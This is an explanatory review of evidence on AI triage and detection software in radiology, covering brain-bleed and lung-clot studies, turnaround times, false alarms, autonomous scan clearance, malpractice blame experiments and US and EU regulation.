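Scans with a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes to report without AI and 149.9 minutes with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* The radiologists' sensitivity was 98.6% without AI and 98.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%. Among the 4,870 bleed-free scans in the period with AI, that means about 34 false reports of bleeding, compared with about 10 at the earlier rate.

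Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* gives possible reasons for the result. The readers were emergency radiologists and neuroradiologists who already found nearly every bleed. The alerts also appeared in a pop-up window outside the reading list, which may have slowed the radiologists. Aidoc objected that doctors often phone in urgent results before they finish the report, so the time to the final report could miss a real gain. The objection is fair, but showing such a gain would require records of the calls. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* adds that the study was not randomized and that Aidoc has since updated the software.

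Triage may work better when the AI's result appears in the reading list. *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O’Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020) reported faster reading of head CTs with a bleed when the software reordered the list. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* (2025) describes a hospital in Seoul that added a bleed score to the list and let two radiologists choose their own order. After the change, the median position of a bleed in the day's reading order moved from about seventh to between first and second.

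Accuracy in Seoul did not change significantly, and the radiologists were right on all six scans that the AI got wrong. Reports also came sooner, including those for scans without a bleed, so the new order cannot be the only cause.

### Why triage saves time in some hospitals and not in others

An alert can save at most the time a scan would otherwise have spent waiting. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* to explain why studies of triage for lung clots have conflicting results. The team, from the FDA and the University of Chicago, compared reporting times at the university's hospital before and after the hospital introduced Aidoc's clot software.

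During work hours, the average time to a first report on a scan with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. At night, on weekends and on holidays, it went from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, which could be due to chance. The difference depends on how busy the radiologists are:

share of time busy = reading time / (number of radiologists × time between new scans)

The average reading time was about 6.2 minutes. From this and the other figures in the study, the standard formula for such queues gives these average waits:

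| | Radiologists | New scan every | Share of time busy | Average wait | Saving predicted by the team's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 3 | 2.17 min | 95% | 36 min | 29.6 min |
| Work hours, one more radiologist | 4 | 2.17 min | 71% | 2.4 min | Close to zero |
| Off-hours | 3 | 3.19 min | 64% | 2.4 min | 2.1 min |

When radiologists are busy 95% of the time, a brief surge in scans creates a long queue, and moving a patient to the front saves that patient a lot of time. With one more radiologist, the queue nearly disappears, and AI triage saves little time. A hospital with long waits could therefore gain as much from hiring a radiologist as from triage software, and hiring would shorten the wait for every patient.

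The model's predictions fit the observed savings only with three radiologists. The department usually had three or four available, so the fit is weaker support for the model than it seems. Thompson and colleagues also had to exclude 5,327 of 16,579 scans because staff had entered a scan time later than the report time.

Other results fit the explanation. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of clots found on scans ordered for other reasons, where the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes. Such scans are rarely urgent, so they can wait for days. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports significantly shorter delays for inpatients and outpatients with a suspected bleed, but not for emergency patients, whose scans radiologists already read first.

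At Yale, triage made no significant difference for 484 emergency patients with serious lung clots. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), reports took just over an hour both before and after triage began, and neither time to treatment nor length of stay improved significantly. Yale's reports took about half an hour by day and two hours at night, the reverse of the pattern in Chicago, so each hospital has to measure its own reporting times.

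*Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) compared 283 head CTs from June 2020 with 289 from June 2021, after a network of remote radiologists had introduced AI. Reports came an average of 26.6 minutes sooner across all scans. But 88% of the patients had no bleed, and moving some scans forward in the queue pushes others back, so reordering alone should leave the overall average about the same. Radiologists may have read faster with AI, or staffing and workload may have changed between the two years. Three of the seven authors work for the software's maker.

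Triage also delays the scans that the AI does not flag, including those with disease it missed. In Chicago this delay was probably tiny, because the radiologists' list included many kinds of scans and, under the model's assumptions, the clot software flagged only about one in 200 of them. The delay would be longer on a list of mostly head CTs with frequent false alarms.

### Does earlier reading help patients?

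The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a hospital where deaths within 30 days of a bleed fell from 27.7% to 17.5% after it introduced Aidoc's software. This would be a large benefit if the software caused it, but other changes at the hospital could also have lowered deaths. In a before-and-after comparison at another hospital, the inpatient stay of patients with a bleed fell from 18.1 to 15.8 days, but the stay of patients without one also fell, from 18.4 to 15.8 days. A bleed alert can hardly explain the second drop, so other changes at that hospital probably shortened both stays.

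Another study in the review estimated how much time AI detection would have saved for 139 patients. Only 17 would have gained 30 minutes or more, and all of them had routine scans. None of the 17 needed emergency surgery or a higher level of care.

Randomization can separate the effect of triage from other changes. The largest such trial here, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, used chest X-rays rather than CT. Researchers randomly switched AI prioritization on or off each day and analyzed 93,326 X-rays. They found no significant difference in the median time to a follow-up CT, which was 53 days in both groups, or to a lung cancer diagnosis, which was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without. Reading an X-ray a few hours sooner makes little difference when patients wait weeks for the next scan.

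### AI during reading

The best data on how much time AI adds to radiologists' work come from the national remote radiology service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) covers 14 months in which the service's radiologists could see the results of the bleed detector CINA as they read scans. The detector had a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1%, well below the 91.4% and 97.5% in the earlier test of CINA. Only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed, so the positive predictive value (PPV) was 21.1%.

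This is the study mentioned earlier in which radiologists typically took over a minute longer on scans that the AI got wrong. Even so, the total time was modest. The 4,464 false alarms each took, on average, about a minute longer to read than an unflagged scan, which adds up to about 77 hours over the 14 months. The study can't show how much the service benefited, because it used the radiologists' reports as the reference standard and so did not measure how many of the 1,192 correctly flagged bleeds they would have missed without AI.

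### Lung nodules: AI during or after the first reading

For lung nodules, researchers have tested AI both during reading and after a first reading. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies with 805 patients.

| | AI during reading | AI after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 3 | 5 |
| Sensitivity without AI | 64% to 72% | 21% to 73% |
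| Sensitivity with AI | 80% to 84% | 38% to 86% |
| Average change in reading time | 11 seconds shorter | 78 seconds longer |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | 499 seconds shorter to 476 longer | 58 seconds shorter to 213 longer |

In the three studies that could be pooled, AI raised sensitivity by about 14 percentage points. Four of the five studies that counted false positives found more with AI, with increases of 0.05 to 1.86 per scan.

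The review gives good reason to think that AI helps radiologists find more nodules, but it doesn't show whether they should use AI during the reading or in a second pass afterward. Only two studies contributed to the time estimate for AI during reading, and its confidence interval spans 16 minutes. A second pass should take longer because the radiologist has to finish one reading before starting another, but even that increase was not statistically significant.

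The studies also date from 2010 to 2022, and some tested older software that did not use deep learning. Many of the extra nodules were 5 mm or smaller, a size that screening programs usually don't act on. For nodules of roughly 6 to 10 mm, which matter more, sensitivity rose by 13.5 percentage points.

In theory, reading the images first without AI keeps the AI's marks from influencing where the radiologist looks. On mammograms, however, it did little to stop radiologists from adopting the AI's wrong advice afterward.

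### How false alarms wear down attention

The number of false alarms in a day depends mainly on specificity:

false alarms = scans × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a radiologist at the VA service reads 40 head CTs in a shift. With a prevalence of 2.7% and a specificity of 92.1%, the AI would raise about three false alarms per shift (40 × 0.973 × 0.079). It would also raise about four correct alerts every five shifts and miss a bleed about once every four shifts. In an emergency department with a prevalence of 10%, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would produce about two false alarms and between three and four correct alerts from the same number of scans.

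After a week at the VA service, the radiologist would have dismissed about 15 alerts and confirmed four. The radiologist might naturally give the next alert only a quick look, which saves time but makes it easier to dismiss a real bleed. Experts interviewed for *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* called this alert fatigue, in which people deliberately ignore alerts or can no longer keep up with them. They blamed the combined volume of alerts from all of a hospital's software. For example, if a hospital runs five detectors on the same scan, each with 95% specificity and independent errors, 23% of healthy scans will trigger at least one false alarm.

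Referring doctors receive too many alerts as well. *The rules of actionable reporting* cites a study in which 46% of emergency radiology reports contained a finding that would require an alert under American College of Radiology advice. If nearly half of all reports arrive with an alert, doctors can no longer use alerts to decide which report to open first.

False alarms can also make radiologists doubt themselves. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists in the VA service. Only 12 said false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 20 said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Some comments mentioned needless consultations with colleagues. Seven said AI had reduced their reading time, and 23 said it made them less likely to overlook a subtle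 bleed on a busy shift.

Only two of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and four said they looked less carefully after a negative result. These are self-reports, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that wrong AI outputs can influence people more than they realize.

None of these studies measured whether false alarms caused radiologists to dismiss real bleeds. In the five-year study of lung clots, radiologists rejected fewer alerts over time, the opposite of what alert fatigue would produce. They accepted most of that software's alerts, whereas about four in five alerts at the VA service were false. Fatigue may therefore depend on the share of alerts that are correct (PPV). A hospital with few bleeds among its scans may need a higher alert threshold than one with many, even though the AI would then miss more bleeds.

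### AI as one of two readers

In one arrangement, the AI and a radiologist read each scan without seeing the other's result, and a second radiologist reads the scans on which they disagree. Some countries already have two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so replacing one of them with AI reduces the radiologists' work. But most CT scans have only one reader, so this arrangement adds work because a second radiologist has to read the scans on which the AI and the first radiologist disagree.

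Existing comparisons show how much work it would take to review every scan on which the AI and the radiologist's report disagree. In Northwell's aneurysm study, they disagreed on 142 of 3,856 scans (3.7%), and expert review of those scans confirmed 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had missed. At the VA service, the detector and the reports disagreed on 4,848 of 58,321 scans (8.3%), or about 11 a day. By the study's reference standard, 92% of those disagreements were false alarms. Reviewing every disagreement therefore looks reasonable for the aneurysm software but wasteful for a detector with so many false alarms.

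The clinician who decides between the AI's opinion and a colleague's can also make mistakes, especially after hundreds of false alarms. If the display hides which opinion came from the AI, the clinician can't simply side with the colleague.

### AI clearing scans alone

If a hospital let this detector clear scans, nobody would read the ones it left unflagged. In the VA data, it left 52,665 scans unflagged, and 384 of them, almost one a day, showed a bleed. The chance of a bleed in an unflagged scan was 0.73%, more than twice the illustrative threshold of 0.28% from the cost rule.

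Clearing scans would also have saved a lot of work. Radiologists spent about 7,600 hours on the unflagged scans, or about 20 hours for each bleed they found among them. But they also looked for strokes, tumors and fractures, which the bleed detector cannot rule out.

Researchers are studying this arrangement for chest X-rays as well as lung screening. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show an abnormality, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images.

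### Whom mock jurors blame

The radiologist who reads a scan usually signs the report and answers for it. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology involve a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Between 2010 and 2025, the average payment in a radiology case was about $344,000.

Two experiments tested how AI affects the blame placed on radiologists. In the first, described by Brown University, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the second, which used only the brain bleed. Its 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke whose CT the AI had flagged. The radiologist saw the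 flag but reported no bleed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused permanent brain damage.

| What the jurors read about the bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (2025)** | |
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
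| **Second experiment (2026)** | |
| AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once, with AI | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

Jurors blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the bleed, perhaps because the AI's finding proved that the bleed was detectable. Bernstein, who led both studies, thinks people tend to regard AI as close to perfect and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. The error rate in the table was the false omission rate (1 − NPV). Disclosing this rate may also have helped the radiologist because jurors who hear that the AI rarely misses a bleed may conclude that a bleed it did miss was very hard to see.

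An AI tool's error rate could help either side in court. A radiologist at the VA service who had dismissed a correct alert could point out that four in five alerts there were false. At a hospital where 95% of alerts are right, the error rate would help the patient's lawyer.

### Better care or defensive agreement?

The first experiment gives radiologists a reason to agree with the AI even when they think it is wrong. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 21 of 65 radiologists said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode it. But agreeing with a false alarm can harm patients. If the VA radiologists had reported a bleed on one in ten of the false alarms to protect themselves, about 446 patients would have received a wrong diagnosis in 14 months. Some might have gone without a clot-dissolving drug they needed. Neither experiment tested how jurors judge a radiologist who followed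 a false alarm, so the legal risk of agreeing is unknown.

The second experiment suggests that reading twice could ease this pressure. Jurors were about as lenient toward the radiologist who read twice as they were when there was no AI in the first experiment. This radiologist also overrode the AI and was also wrong, so the jurors were not rewarding agreement with the AI. A radiologist who expects to be judged this fairly can dismiss a false alarm with less fear.

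They seem to have rewarded a careful procedure rather than better care, because the patient suffered the same harm in both versions. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* says that the extra reading should, in theory, reduce automation bias and improve accuracy. The mammogram evidence for this is weak. If the legal protection mattered more than the reading, radiologists might record a hasty first opinion just to have one on file. A hospital that adopts double reading should therefore check whether the practice finds more disease, not only whether it helps in court.

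Both experiments are a weak guide to real court trials because participants judged a short written case, without the weeks of evidence and opposing experts that a jury may hear. The second experiment also covered only cases in which the AI was right, so it is still unknown whether a first reading protects a radiologist who then accepts a wrong negative from the AI.

An AI result that arrives late can also create a legal problem. Some of the VA radiologists said the result sometimes arrived after they had finished dictating, and one feared that it could "frame" them. If a late result stays in the patient's record, the radiologist may appear to have ignored it. A hospital can prevent this misunderstanding by logging when each result became available and when someone opened it.

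### What US and EU rules require

US law treats software that analyzes medical images as a medical device. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy on some other software that supports medical decisions, but image analysis still needs authorization. The federal rule for CT triage software (section 892.2080 of Title 21) describes a product that notifies clinicians but does not remove scans from the reading list, so every patient's scan still gets the usual reading by default. A company that wanted its software to clear normal scans without a clinician reading them would need a different authorization.

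The FDA regulates products rather than the practice of medicine, so it does not tell radiologists how to check an alert. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These reporting rules do not require anyone to measure how often a program misses disease at a particular hospital. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices plan how they will monitor performance after sale, but guidance is not binding.

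The EU's AI Act goes further on human oversight. It classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside safety assessment, as most software that reads CT scans does. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act also names automation bias as a risk that overseers should be able to guard against. Hospitals must assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to act, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require a radiologist to read every scan, so it doesn't by itself rule out AI that clears scans alone.

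In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had also proposed, in December 2025, moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly. The EU's medical device rules already require makers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents.

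Makers may also have to answer for more of the harm. A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. A patient can then seek compensation from a program's maker without proving negligence, but must still show that the program was defective and caused the harm. That may be difficult when a radiologist read the same scan and also missed the bleed.
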